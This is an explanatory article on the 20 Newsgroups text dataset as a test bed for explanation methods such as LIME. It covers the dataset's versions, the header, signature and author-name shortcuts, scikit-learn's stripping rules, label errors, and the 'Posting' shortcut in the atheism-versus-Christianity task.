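# The 20 Newsgroups Dataset as a Test of Explanation Methods: Strengths, Artefacts and Known Shortcuts

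## What 20 Newsgroups is and why explanation methods are tested on it

20 Newsgroups is a collection of nearly 20,000 messages posted to internet discussion groups in 1993. The messages come from 20 groups, on subjects such as hockey, cryptography, Apple hardware and Christianity, and each is labelled with its group's name. Machine learning researchers use the collection mainly for text classification. They train a classifier on some of the messages and measure how often it assigns the others to the right group. Since the mid-2010s, they have also used it to test explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input, or the internal features, that led a model to its output. For a message about the moon, such a method might single out the word "orbit" as the main reason a classifier chose the space group.

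### Usenet and the origin of the collection

Chip Salzenberg, in an introduction for new users, described Usenet as a worldwide distributed discussion system. It has no central server. Users post articles to one or more newsgroups, and the computers that carry those groups pass the articles on to one another. Group names form a hierarchy, so sci.space and sci.med both belong to the science branch. The Linux Documentation Project notes in its networking guide that a group's name alone often makes its subject clear. A newsgroup can therefore serve as a label for its posts, which users sorted by topic when they chose where to send them.

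It is less certain who assembled the collection than the usual citation suggests. Papers that use it cite Ken Lang's *NewsWeeder* (1995), which describes a filter that learned from readers' ratings which Usenet articles to show them. The summary in *20 Newsgroups* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, credits Lang with collecting the posts, "probably" for that paper, but adds that he does not explicitly mention the collection in it. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University donated the posts to the University of California, Irvine, in September 1999. The record there, UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), lists two earlier uses, Joachims's 1996 technical report and Mitchell's 1997 textbook.

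The table below groups the 20 classes by subject and gives post counts from the version of the dataset that splits training and test posts by date.

| Subject | Newsgroups | Posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | comp.graphics, comp.windows.x, comp.os.ms-windows.misc, comp.sys.mac.hardware, comp.sys.ibm.pc.hardware | 4,891 |
| Vehicles and sport | rec.autos, rec.motorcycles, rec.sport.baseball, rec.sport.hockey | 3,979 |
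| Science | sci.crypt, sci.electronics, sci.med, sci.space | 3,952 |
| Politics | talk.politics.guns, talk.politics.mideast, talk.politics.misc | 2,625 |
| Religion | alt.atheism, soc.religion.christian, talk.religion.misc | 2,424 |
| Sales | misc.forsale | 975 |

Groups in the same family vary in how similar their topics are. The two hardware groups differ mostly in the make of computer, while sci.crypt and sci.med share little beyond their prefix. Posters in the three religion groups argue about the same things, even though the groups sit in three different branches of Usenet. Confusing hockey with medicine is therefore a worse error than confusing alt.atheism with talk.religion.misc, because a post in one of those two groups may suit the other equally well.

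### Three versions and a split by date

Researchers work with three versions of the collection, which Hugging Face's *20Newsgroup dataset*, the script that loads them, describes one by one.

| Version | Posts | Cross-posts | Header lines | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19,997 | yes | all | none |
| "18828" | 18,828 | no | only From and Subject | none |
| By date | 18,846 | no | all except Xref, Newsgroups, Path, Followup-To and Date | 11,314 for training, 7,532 for testing |

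The original version was meant to hold 1,000 posts per group, but soc.religion.christian has only 997. A cross-post is an article that its author sent to several groups at once, so the original version can contain the same text under two labels. According to the UCI record, about 4% of the articles are cross-posts. In the counts on Hugging Face, talk.religion.misc shrinks by 372 posts between the original and the version by date, talk.politics.misc by 225 and alt.atheism by 201, while rec.sport.hockey loses only one. Cross-posting was evidently more common among groups with overlapping subjects. If a post went to both alt.atheism and talk.religion.misc, its one remaining label presumably depends on which copy the maintainer kept, and no word in the text could show which that was.

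In the version by date, the training posts are older than the test posts. *Real world datasets*, a guide to the data that comes with the Python library scikit-learn, describes the split as posts before and after "a specific date". But the training set has 60% of the posts in each of the 20 groups, to within one post, and a single date could hardly produce that. The cutoff date is probably different for each group.

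Researchers also choose whether to remove headers, signatures and quoted text from the posts. The loading function in scikit-learn has an option that does this, and the guide recommends it for evaluating classifiers because scores without that material are lower and more realistic. Hugging Face also offers a ready-made copy of this stripped version. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example in the scikit-learn documentation, explains that the option is off by default because the removal relies on simple heuristics that are neither perfect nor standard. Two papers that report results "on 20 Newsgroups" may therefore have trained their models on rather different text, and for a study of explanations that difference can matter more than the choice of model.

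### The parts of a post

The following invented post has the form of a typical article in the by-date version. The words in square brackets label its parts and would not appear in the file.

```
[HEADER]
From: rolf@physics.example.edu (Rolf Lindqvist)
Subject: Re: Cheap ways to the moon
Organization: Example University, Physics
Lines: 8

[QUOTATION]
In article <1993Apr12.0915@delta.example.com>, Tina Marsh writes:
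> Could a small probe get there on solar power?

[BODY]
Yes, but slowly. An ion engine would need months
to raise the orbit far enough.

[SIGNATURE]
--
Rolf Lindqvist      "Per aspera ad astra"
```

The header gives the software and the reader the author's name, subject line and institution. The quotation repeats part of the message that the author is answering, and its first line gives an article number and a name. The body is the author's own message. The signature is a block that the author's program adds to every message, whatever its topic, and it can be much longer than the body. One sample post in Hugging Face's *20 News Groups* consists of a one-sentence request for information and a word of thanks, followed by a signature with a name, two e-mail addresses and a drawing in keyboard characters.

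A reader would place the invented post in sci.space because of "moon", "probe" and "orbit", but a classifier could also use the author's name. If Rolf Lindqvist wrote to sci.space every day and to no other group, his name would predict the group at least as well as "orbit" does. Names, institutions and article numbers are artefacts, which are properties of the data that come from how people wrote, sent or collected the posts rather than from their topic. An artefact becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in this dataset but has no lasting connection with the topic. Lindqvist's name would be a shortcut because he may start posting about motorcycles, and other people's posts about space will lack his name.

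### From words to numbers

Most classifiers need numbers as input, and the simplest way to turn a post into numbers is the bag of words. It consists of a count for every word in the vocabulary and keeps no record of the order. Take two sentences as a miniature collection:

- The probe left the orbit.
- The goalie left the ice.

In the bag for the first sentence, "the" has a count of 2, "probe", "left" and "orbit" each have a count of 1, and "goalie" and "ice" have a count of 0. The sentence "The orbit left the probe" would have the same bag, although it means something different or nothing at all.

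Raw counts make "the" the most prominent word in both sentences, which is of no help in telling space from hockey. Tf-idf, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, corrects this by multiplying each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word:

weight of a word in a document = count in the document × ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. "The" and "left" occur in both sentences, so their weight is zero because ln(2/2) = 0. "Probe" and "orbit" each occur in one of the two, so each gets 1 × ln(2/1), about 0.69. Software often uses a smoothed formula that gives common words a small weight instead of zero, but the principle is the same. The vectors for real posts are long and mostly zeros. Scikit-learn's guide reports a vocabulary of 34,118 words for the 2,034 training posts of four groups, and the average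 post contains 159 of them.

### Relevance scores, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier scores a text for sci.space by multiplying each word's tf-idf value by a learned number and adding the results. This is an additive model, meaning that its score for a class is a sum of separate contributions, one per word. Those contributions are a complete explanation of the score. If the learned number is 2 for "orbit" and 1 for "probe", then in the first sentence "orbit" contributes 1.39 and "probe" 0.69, for a total of 2.08.

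In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on all the others, so an explanation method has to estimate each word's contribution. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, define such a method as a function φ(t, k, X), which assigns a relevance score to each position t in a text X for a class k. If φ(t, k, X) is greater than φ(t′, k, X), the word at position t contributed more than the word at t′ to the model's decision, or possible decision, for class k. The scores are approximations, and every method introduces its own errors, so the methods need to be tested. The main difficulty in testing them is that nobody knows the true contributions.

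An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model used, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The two often go together, as they would if an explanation highlighted "orbit" in a post about the moon, so a plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one.

A post from sci.electronics shows how an explanation method and a human annotator can disagree about which words are relevant. Its author, Joel Kolstad, joins a discussion of whether radio signals can measure distance. Poerner and colleagues had a neural network classify the post and explained the result with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the score of the chosen class and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The method marked "Kolstad" as relevant. The person who annotated the post by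 hand did not, and few people would, since a surname has nothing to do with electronics. But 11 of the name's 13 occurrences in the collection are in sci.electronics, which supplies only about one post in twenty, so the name is useful evidence for any classifier that learns from word statistics.

So the explanation is implausible but probably faithful. Poerner and colleagues infer the network's use of the name from the counts, which show that the name was a good clue but not that this network relied on it. To show that, one would want to remove the name and see whether the score falls. They are still right that a good explanation method should reflect what the model relies on, even where a person would rely on something else. An explanation that highlighted "radio" and "distance" in Kolstad's post would please most readers, but if the network had used the name, the explanation would mislead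 them about how the network classified the post.

### Why researchers chose this collection

Researchers test explanation methods on 20 Newsgroups partly because of cost. The labels came free with the posts, whereas annotators need time and pay to mark the relevant words in a text. Poerner and colleagues attribute the small size and narrow scope of hand-made benchmarks to the cost of human labour. The data are also free, and the current UCI entry, cited as Mitchell (1997), *Twenty Newsgroups*, licenses them for any use with attribution.

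Experiments on 20 Newsgroups need very little computing. In a scikit-learn example, the developers trained eight kinds of classifier on the stripped posts of four groups. Seven took less than a quarter of a second each, and the slowest took a second and a half. Speed matters more for research on explanations than for classification, because some explanation methods run the model many times on altered versions of a text. One method that Poerner and colleagues tested classifies 3,000 short fragments of a document to explain a single decision.

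The results are also easy to judge. It takes a radiologist to tell whether an explanation of a chest X-ray makes sense, but almost anyone can tell whether "goalie" belongs to hockey. This advantage shrinks as the topics become more similar. In scikit-learn's example, which includes both alt.atheism and talk.religion.misc, the classifier often confused the two groups, and the word "god" counted in favour of both. A person who sees "god" at the top of an explanation for an alt.atheism post can call it reasonable without learning why the classifier preferred one group to the other.

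A less obvious attraction is that single words carry most of the evidence. The groups have keyword-driven labels, which one can mostly guess from a few single words, without grammar or word order. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) report that naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that treats each word as separate evidence, assigned 89% of posts to the right one of the 20 groups, where random guessing would give 5%. That figure may overstate how much the words in the body reveal, since the original files include a header line that names the newsgroup. On stripped posts from four groups, the eight classifiers in scikit-learn's example, all working from bags of words, reached accuracies between 70% and 78%, even though two of the groups were about religion. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 29% of the time.

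If a few words determine which newsgroup a post belongs to, the right explanation should be short, and a researcher can roughly predict which words it will contain. This makes explanation methods easier to test. For example, a method that gives "yesterday" the highest relevance score for sci.space has probably made a mistake.

The last reason for the collection's popularity is probably that it also contains real shortcuts, which nobody planted. They arose from the way people used Usenet, much as shortcuts arise in data from hospitals or courts, and a good explanation method should reveal them. The method LIME became widely known through such a shortcut, in a classifier that told alt.atheism from soc.religion.christian. But these shortcuts also make the keyword-driven labels less convenient for testing explanations. Researchers who count an explanation as correct when it names topic words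 assume that the model used topic words. On unstripped posts, that assumption can fail for any message that contains a regular contributor's name, and even an ordinary word like "yesterday" might be part of somebody's signature.

### Small context and large context

Even a careful test based on topic labels can exercise only some of what a language model does. Poerner and colleagues distinguish small-context tasks, which a model can solve by finding and weighing short, self-contained indicators such as words and phrases, from large-context tasks, which require it to connect words that are far apart.

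Their example of a large-context task is predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", the verb must be singular because its subject is the telescope. After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", it must be plural because its subject is the children. Both fragments contain the same three nouns in the same order and end in "telescope", so no single nearby word gives the answer, and a model has to work out the structure of the whole sentence.

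Assigning posts to newsgroups is a small-context task, and Poerner and colleagues use 20 Newsgroups as an example of one, alongside a set of customer reviews that a model must rate as positive or negative. An explanation method can do well on such data if it reliably finds the few words that each matter more or less on their own. Testing a method on newsgroup posts cannot show whether it would also point to "telescope" in the first fragment and "children" in the second.

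## What gives the newsgroup away: headers, signatures, quotations and names

A few strongly predictive words are enough to identify the newsgroup of most posts, but many of those words have nothing to do with the topic. The scikit-learn developers show this with posts from alt.atheism, talk.religion.misc, comp.graphics and sci.space. They train a classifier on complete posts from the by-date version, train it again on posts stripped of headers, signatures and quotations, and compare the words that most influence its predictions in each case.

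### How "keith" became a word for atheism

The developers use a ridge classifier, an additive model with weights chosen so that a group's score is close to 1 for posts from that group and close to −1 for all others. They rank words by multiplying each word's weight by its average tf-idf value over all training posts, so a word must have a large weight and be fairly common to reach the top five.

| Newsgroup | Top five words, complete posts | Top five words, stripped posts |
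| --- | --- | --- |
| alt.atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| comp.graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| sci.space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| talk.religion.misc | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

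With complete posts, two of the five words for alt.atheism are "keith" and "caltech", the short name of the California Institute of Technology. To find out why, the developers printed the first training post that contains "caltech". Its author, Jon Livesey, was posting from the computer maker Silicon Graphics. He is arguing about whether animals can act morally, and his reply begins with this line:

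```
In article <1qlettINN8oi@gap.caltech.edu>, keith@cco.caltech.edu (Keith Allan Schneider) writes:
```

The software that turns posts into numbers splits text at punctuation marks and ignores capitalization, so this line alone contributes "keith" twice and "caltech" twice. People who answered Schneider copied his address into their replies, so his name also marks posts he did not write. The argument was long, and Livesey wonders in the same post "how many times we have been round this loop". Further down, a line from an earlier round contains Livesey's own address, which Schneider had quoted.

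The printed post shows how the two words get into other people's messages, but not how often. Schneider's own posts would have the same address in their headers. The developers did not count his posts or the messages from other people that contain the words.

After stripping, both words are gone from the list, along with "university", "com" and "access", and the vocabulary shrinks from 7,831 words to 5,316. "Atheists" is also gone, perhaps because it was on the list only because of subject lines. The subject of Livesey's post is "Re: Morality? (was Re: <Political Atheists?)", and replies normally repeat the subject, so a word can appear in many headers without anyone retyping it.

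The words left for alt.atheism are weak clues. The group shares its obvious vocabulary with talk.religion.misc, so the classifier relies on words like "say", "people" and "don" (presumably "don't" cut off at the apostrophe). If an explanation highlights "say", the explanation method may be wrong, or it may be correctly showing that the classifier uses a weak clue.

"Thanks" and "does" stay in the list for comp.graphics, probably because people went there with questions ("does anyone know...") and thanked their readers in advance. These words reflect how people used the group, not its topic, so they are artefacts too. Stripping cannot remove them because they are in the body of the post.

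### What stripping does to the score

The worked example displays the ridge classifier's errors only as charts. For numbers one has to turn to the user guide, where scikit-learn's developers test a multinomial naive Bayes classifier on the same four groups. The multinomial variant works from how often each word occurs in each group. The developers report its macro F1 score. For a single group, precision is the share of the classifier's picks that are right, recall is the share of the group's posts that it finds, and F1 combines the two:

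F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of about 0.69. The macro score is the average over the four groups, whatever their size.

| Training posts | Test posts | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| complete | complete | 0.882 |
| complete | stripped | 0.773 |
| stripped | stripped | 0.770 |

Removing headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts alone lowers the classifier's score by 0.109. The developers attribute this to the loss of "metadata that has little to do with topic classification", which is only partly fair. The header includes the subject line, often the plainest statement of the topic in the post, and a quotation usually concerns the same subject as the reply. The classifier therefore loses evidence about the topic as well as shortcuts, and the size of the drop cannot be used to work out how much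 of the original score came from shortcuts.

Stripping the training posts as well lowers the classifier's score by only another 0.003, equivalent to about four of the 1,353 test posts. The guide says the classifier "loses even more", but this difference is too small to mean anything. The classifier trained on complete posts did just as well on stripped text as the one trained on stripped posts, so it must have learned the topic words along with the names. This may be specific to naive Bayes, which estimates the frequency of each word separately. A ridge classifier or a neural network fits all its weights together, so a highly predictive name can take some of the weight that a topic word would otherwise get.

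The version 0.18 edition of scikit-learn's guide, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, gives the same three scores, but an earlier edition gives 0.883, 0.784 and 0.732. In that earlier edition, the developers used the default averaging of the time and switched to Bernoulli naive Bayes for the third score. This variant registers only whether a word occurs, not how often. A reader of that edition would conclude that stripping the training posts lowers the score by another five points, but the drop almost disappears when the classifier stays the same throughout.

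### The cues by type

Scikit-learn's developers added the stripping option because classifiers were learning from material that would be useless for text from any other source or year than these groups in 1993. The note accompanying the change, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, reports that "nntp", "posting" and "host" are among the most informative words for many classifiers. The table lists the main types of cue.

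| Cue | Example | Why it predicts the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header fields | NNTP-Posting-Host, Distribution | Some groups' posts have the field more often than others' |
| Organisations and mail domains | "university", "caltech", "com" | Regular contributors write from the same few institutions |
| Signatures | a favourite quotation under every message | The block identifies the author, who keeps returning to the same group |
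| Quoted text | "In article ... writes:" | Replies contain names and passages from other posts in the group |
| Prolific posters | "keith", "livesey" | A few people wrote much of the text |
| Shared threads | "Re: Morality?" | Replies repeat the subject line and often the same names |

NNTP is the protocol that computers use to exchange Usenet articles, and the NNTP-Posting-Host field names the machine from which the author posted. The field appears more often in some groups than in others, so its presence helps predict the group even if a classifier ignores the machine's name.

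Mail domains can be hard to tell apart from topic words. "Nasa" is in the top five for sci.space, where people discuss the agency's missions, but some of them may also have written from an address ending in nasa.gov. An explanation that highlights "nasa" is plausible either way, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the classifier used the topic or the address. The word stays in the top five after stripping, so at least part of its influence comes from the discussion.

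Signatures can be just as misleading. A Hugging Face copy of alt.atheism and soc.religion.christian posts, with the headers removed, includes a short enquiry about a Bible research institute. The signature quotes John White, beginning "Seek God and you will find". A classifier could rely on "God" in the signature, and the explanation would look sensible, even though the author might attach the same quotation to a question about his printer.

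Names are easiest to see in the 0.18 edition of scikit-learn's guide, which lists the naive Bayes classifier's top ten words for each group. The words for alt.atheism include "keith", "caltech", "livesey" and "sgi", the last two from Livesey's address. The list for talk.religion.misc includes "kent" and "sandvik", which look like one person's first and last name, and the list for sci.space includes "henry" and "toronto", probably another regular poster and his university. The current guide still discusses such names, but its lists consist almost entirely of words like "the" and "of" and no longer show them.

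These lists rank words by their probability within a group, not by how well they separate that group from the others. "Edu" is in all four, so it is not necessarily a useful clue.

According to *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a critique of how researchers use standard datasets, 3% of the contributors account for about a third of the text in the collection. A classifier can therefore easily learn these people's names, addresses and habits of speech. The habits would remain even if the names were removed. If Livesey is fond of the word "instinctive", for example, a classifier can use it to predict the atheism newsgroup, as happened with "keith".

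The split by date reduces the effect of shared threads but does not eliminate it. If a thread was running at the cutoff, its earlier messages are in the training set and its later replies are in the test set. Those replies may quote training posts word for word, so the classifier may be tested partly on text it was trained on. Random splits, which researchers have to make themselves for the other two versions, are worse in this respect because they can scatter any thread across both sets.

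### Why one group has different headers

The word "Posting" is common in alt.atheism and almost absent from soc.religion.christian, probably because soc.religion.christian had a moderator. Humanist's *Electric Mystic*, a directory of religious discussion groups, lists the moderator as Charles Hedrick, with an address at Rutgers University.

Users cannot post directly to a moderated group. The news software mails their messages to the moderators unless the header has a line beginning with "Approved", according to instructions for contributors from the moderators of *.answers, another set of moderated groups. Hedrick would therefore have received each message by mail and posted it himself. The technical lines in the header would then come from his system, not the author's, and if he posted on the computer that stored the news, there may have been no NNTP-Posting-Host line.

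This last step is a guess, since neither document mentions that field. The original version of the collection keeps all header lines, so one could test the guess by checking whether the group's posts have an "Approved" line and lack a posting host. If the guess is right, a classifier that relies on "Posting" has learned a pattern that comes from the way one man in New Jersey ran the newsgroup.

### How the loader strips a post

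The rules for stripping are in the source code of scikit-learn's loading function, which the software distributor Debian publishes as Debian's *_twenty_newsgroups.py*. The loader applies them in a fixed order:

1. **Headers:** delete everything up to the first blank line.
2. **Signatures:** find the last line that is blank or consists only of hyphens, and delete everything from there to the end. If there is no such line, leave the post alone.
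3. **Quotations:** delete every line that begins with ">", "|", "In article" or "Quoted from", and every line that contains "writes in", "writes:", "wrote:", "says:" or "said:".

The first rule follows the standard format of Usenet articles and is reliable, unlike the other two.

All three rules work on the invented post about a moon probe in the previous section. The first removes the header, the second cuts the post off at the two hyphens above Rolf Lindqvist's name, and the third removes Tina Marsh's question and the line that introduces it. Only Lindqvist's two-line answer is left.

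But if Lindqvist had no signature, his post without its header would consist of the quotation, a blank line and the answer. The last blank line would be the one above the answer, so the second rule would delete the answer as if it were a signature. The third rule would then delete the quotation, leaving only the post's label, sci.space. If the loader removed quotations before signatures, the answer would survive, because it would be a single paragraph with no blank line above it. A longer message without a signature loses only its last paragraph, whichever of the two rules comes first.

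*ISBC* (2026), a paper on turning texts into short binary codes, kept only posts that had at least 20 characters after stripping. This excluded 362 of the 11,314 training posts (3.2%) and 263 of the 7,532 test posts (3.5%), which gives a rough idea of how many posts end up empty or nearly empty. Some of these may have had little text of their own to begin with. When researchers keep such posts, the classifier has to guess, and an explanation method has almost nothing to highlight.

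The quotation rule can also delete the author's own text. In a religious discussion, a line such as "As Jesus said: love your enemies" disappears because it contains "said:". In sci.electronics, people sometimes drew circuits with keyboard characters, and the rule deletes any line of a drawing that starts with a vertical bar. The damage probably differs between groups, since hockey posts are less likely to quote scripture or include circuit drawings.

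Other artefacts get past the rules:

- If a signature has a line of hyphens above and below it, the search stops at the lower line. The loader deletes that one line and keeps the signature.
- If a signature contains a blank line, the loader deletes only the part below it.
- If people mark quotations with a colon or with the quoted author's initials, the lines do not begin with ">" or "|" and remain in the text.
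- If the introduction to a quotation differs slightly from the expected wording, it remains too. A header-free post on Hugging Face has a line that begins with "In Message-ID" and ends with a man's name, his address at Carnegie Mellon and "writes," with a comma. The rule requires "In article" or a colon.

Rules that strip headers, signatures and quotations cannot remove names from the body of a message. If someone begins a paragraph with "Keith, you have missed my point", the name stays. A surname in an explanation for the stripped version may therefore reflect something the classifier learned rather than an error in the explanation method. Searching the training posts for the surname would show whether the classifier could have learned it.

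### Wrong labels, overlapping groups and duplicates

Even perfect stripping of headers, signatures and quotations would not correct wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten popular datasets, including the 20 Newsgroups test set.

The search for wrong labels began with confident learning, an algorithm that picks out posts that may be mislabelled. It uses the probabilities that a classifier predicts for posts it was not trained on. Each group's threshold is the average probability that the classifier assigns to that group on posts with that label. If a post labelled sci.med has a probability for sci.space above the sci.space threshold, it counts as a likely sci.space post. From these counts the algorithm estimates the total number of wrong labels. It then flags that many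 posts, starting with those where the probability of another group most exceeds that of the labelled group.

The algorithm flagged 93 posts. Five paid workers independently judged whether each one belonged to the given group, the group the classifier predicted, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the given group alone. This applied to 82 posts, or 1.09% of the test set, compared with an average of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets.

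| Workers' verdict on the 82 posts | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier's group fits better | 22 |
| Both groups fit | 12 |
| Neither group fits | 5 |
| No majority for any answer | 43 |

The workers agreed on a better label for only 22 posts, about 0.3% of the test set. For more than half of the 82 posts, they did not agree on any answer. This is not surprising, because a newsgroup label records where the author sent the post, so it cannot be wrong in the way that "dog" is wrong for a photograph of a cat. The workers were judging whether each post suited its group.

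The 1.09% is also a lower bound, since the workers saw only the flagged posts. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check a sample of unflagged images, and the experts found fault with the labels of 16%. The researchers did not do this for 20 Newsgroups. The classifier used to flag posts worked from tf-idf values, so it would rarely have flagged a post whose vocabulary matched its label, even if a careful reader would have moved the post to another newsgroup.

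Off-topic posts are few, but they can spoil a test of explanations. Suppose someone sent a message about satellites to sci.med. The classifier chooses sci.space, and the explanation correctly highlights "satellite". A researcher who expects medical words because of the label would count that as a failure of the explanation method.

Posts that would suit several groups are probably a bigger problem than posts in the wrong one. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) mentions as one cause that a poster may not have known a similar group existed. A question about a monitor that works with both a PC and a Macintosh would fit either hardware group. If the question mentions neither machine, nothing in the text justifies its label, and a classifier that labels it correctly has either guessed or used an artefact. High accuracy on such pairs of groups is therefore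 a reason to look for shortcuts.

The by-date version may also contain a few duplicates, since *Standardness Clouds Meaning* reports that the "18828" version has even fewer. Removing exact copies would miss a notice that its author posted again with a new date or price. If one copy falls in the training set and the other in the test set, any odd word in the notice becomes a reliable clue to its newsgroup.

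Readers often cannot tell from a paper whether these clues could have affected its results. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* reviews 15 machine learning papers that use 20 Newsgroups, and many of them describe it only as about 20,000 documents in 20 classes, which fits all three versions of the dataset.

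## LIME on atheism and Christianity: finding the shortcut

The best-known shortcut in 20 Newsgroups appears in the task of telling alt.atheism posts from soc.religion.christian posts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier that labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. They then explained one of its decisions with a new method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The most important words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the header and have nothing to do with religion.

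LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's output for a given text. The ridge classifier in the previous section has one weight per word, so scikit-learn's developers could list the words with the largest influence. Ribeiro and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel, which classifies a post by its similarity to individual training posts and so has no word weights to list.

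### How LIME explains one post

LIME makes many copies of a post with some of the words missing and records how the classifier's output changes. For text, the procedure has six steps:

1. List the different words in the post and give each a 1, for "present".
2. Choose at random how many words to keep, then choose at random which ones. Change the 1 to a 0 for all the others.
3. Turn the result back into text, run the classifier on it and record the probability of the class in question.
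4. Give this copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Fit a small additive model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. The weights of its words are the relevance scores.

With 5,000 copies and a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop.

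The additive model should have as small a weighted loss as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the copies. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the original post.
- z is a copy with words missing, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros.
- f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy.
- g(z′) is the additive model's estimate of that probability, the sum of the weights of the words still present.
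- πₓ(z) is the closeness weight from step 4.

The difference f(z) − g(z′) is therefore the additive model's error on one copy, and errors on copies closer to the original count for more. The weight is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance. If a post has 100 different words and a copy keeps 81 of them, the distance between their two rows of ones and zeros is 1 − √0.81 = 0.1. With σ = 0.25, that copy has a weight of 0.85. A copy that keeps only 25 words is at a distance of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.02.

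An explanation with hundreds of words would be useless to a reader, so LIME gives at most K words a nonzero weight. It picks these words with lasso, a kind of regression that sets most weights to zero, because trying every possible set of K words would take far too long. It then calculates their weights by least squares.

To see what the scores mean, suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of atheism if it contains "Posting" or "Host" and 0.4 if it contains neither. The table shows the four possible copies, with made-up closeness weights, and the best additive model for them. The model includes a constant, which can be treated as a word that is always present.

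| Words kept | Classifier | Closeness weight | Additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Posting" and "Host" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.93 |
| only "Posting" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| only "Host" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

Deleting either word alone makes no difference to this classifier, so a method that deletes one word at a time would miss both. LIME sometimes deletes both at once, and here it gives each a score of 0.10. If all four copies had the same weight, each word would score 0.25, even though only σ had changed and not the classifier. LIME's scores therefore describe the classifier's behaviour within a chosen distance of the post.

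Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on product reviews, not on newsgroup posts. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple classifiers, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to an SVM that can draw on every word of a post.

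### Counting "Posting"

The explanation for the SVM included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The first two are parts of the header field NNTP-Posting-Host, and "Re" usually starts a reply's subject line. Ribeiro and colleagues then found "Posting" in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them from alt.atheism.

Hugging Face counts 480 training posts from alt.atheism and 599 from soc.religion.christian in the by-date version, 1,079 in all. With these class sizes, the percentages mean that about 237 posts contain "Posting", and two or three of those are Christian. A blog post by one of LIME's developers, *LIME* (2016), gives more exact figures, with 21.6% of posts containing the word and two of those being Christian.

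| Training posts | alt.atheism | soc.religion.christian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| with "Posting" | about 231 | 2 |
| without "Posting" | about 249 | 597 |
| all | 480 | 599 |

The likelihood ratio compares how common the word is in the two groups:

(231 / 480) / (2 / 599) ≈ 0.481 / 0.0033 ≈ 144

A post from alt.atheism is about 144 times as likely to contain "Posting" as one from soc.religion.christian. The odds that a post comes from alt.atheism are 480 to 599, or 0.8 to 1, before the word is taken into account, and about 115 to 1 afterwards. The ratio of 144 is imprecise because only two Christian posts contain the word (with three, it would be about 96), but on any plausible estimate few words about religion could distinguish the two newsgroups as strongly.

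"Posting" alone can't account for the SVM's 94% accuracy, because more than half of the atheist posts do not contain it. A classifier that chose atheism for every post with "Posting" and Christianity for every other post would be right on about 77% of the training posts, compared with 56% for always choosing Christianity. The SVM must have used other words as well. Some may have been relevant words about religion, and others were probably names, since Ribeiro and colleagues report that the names of prolific posters become important once the headers are removed.

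The blog post also explains why testing did not expose the shortcut. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test posts, and again only two of those are from soc.religion.christian. The word was as useful in the test as in training, so relying on it improved the test score. The pattern probably arose because the Christian group's moderator posted everybody's messages himself, as the previous section described.

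The counts show that "Posting" was an excellent clue, but not whether a classifier relied on such header words. The blog post tests this on one newsgroup post by deleting "Host" and "NNTP". The classifier, a random forest of 500 decision trees that vote, had a test accuracy of 92.4% and gave the post a 0.57 probability of atheism. LIME's scores for the two words were 0.14 and 0.12, so without them the probability should have been about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. According to the blog post, the actual result was close to that. Deleting two header words therefore changed the decision from atheism to Christianity, although the message itself was the same. The analysis of "Kolstad" in the electronics post lacked this check.

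The result doesn't depend on one piece of software either. In Salesforce's *LIME for text classification*, a worked example for the company's explanation library, the top ten words for an atheist post are "Host", "NNTP", "Posting", "edu", "Organization", "an", "Lines", "post", "Subject" and "anyone". Six of the ten are parts of header field names, and "edu" is the ending of university addresses. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.923.

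The problem was known before LIME revealed it. Scikit-learn's guide already warned that classifiers learned from the headers, so Ribeiro and colleagues had reason to look there. But the warning had not reached everyone. They write that many researchers had published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere. They also cite a study by Groce and colleagues in which users looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing anything seriously wrong with the data. This is plausible, because a shortcut that works produces correct answers, so somebody who studies only the mistakes will rarely see it.

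### The religion web pages
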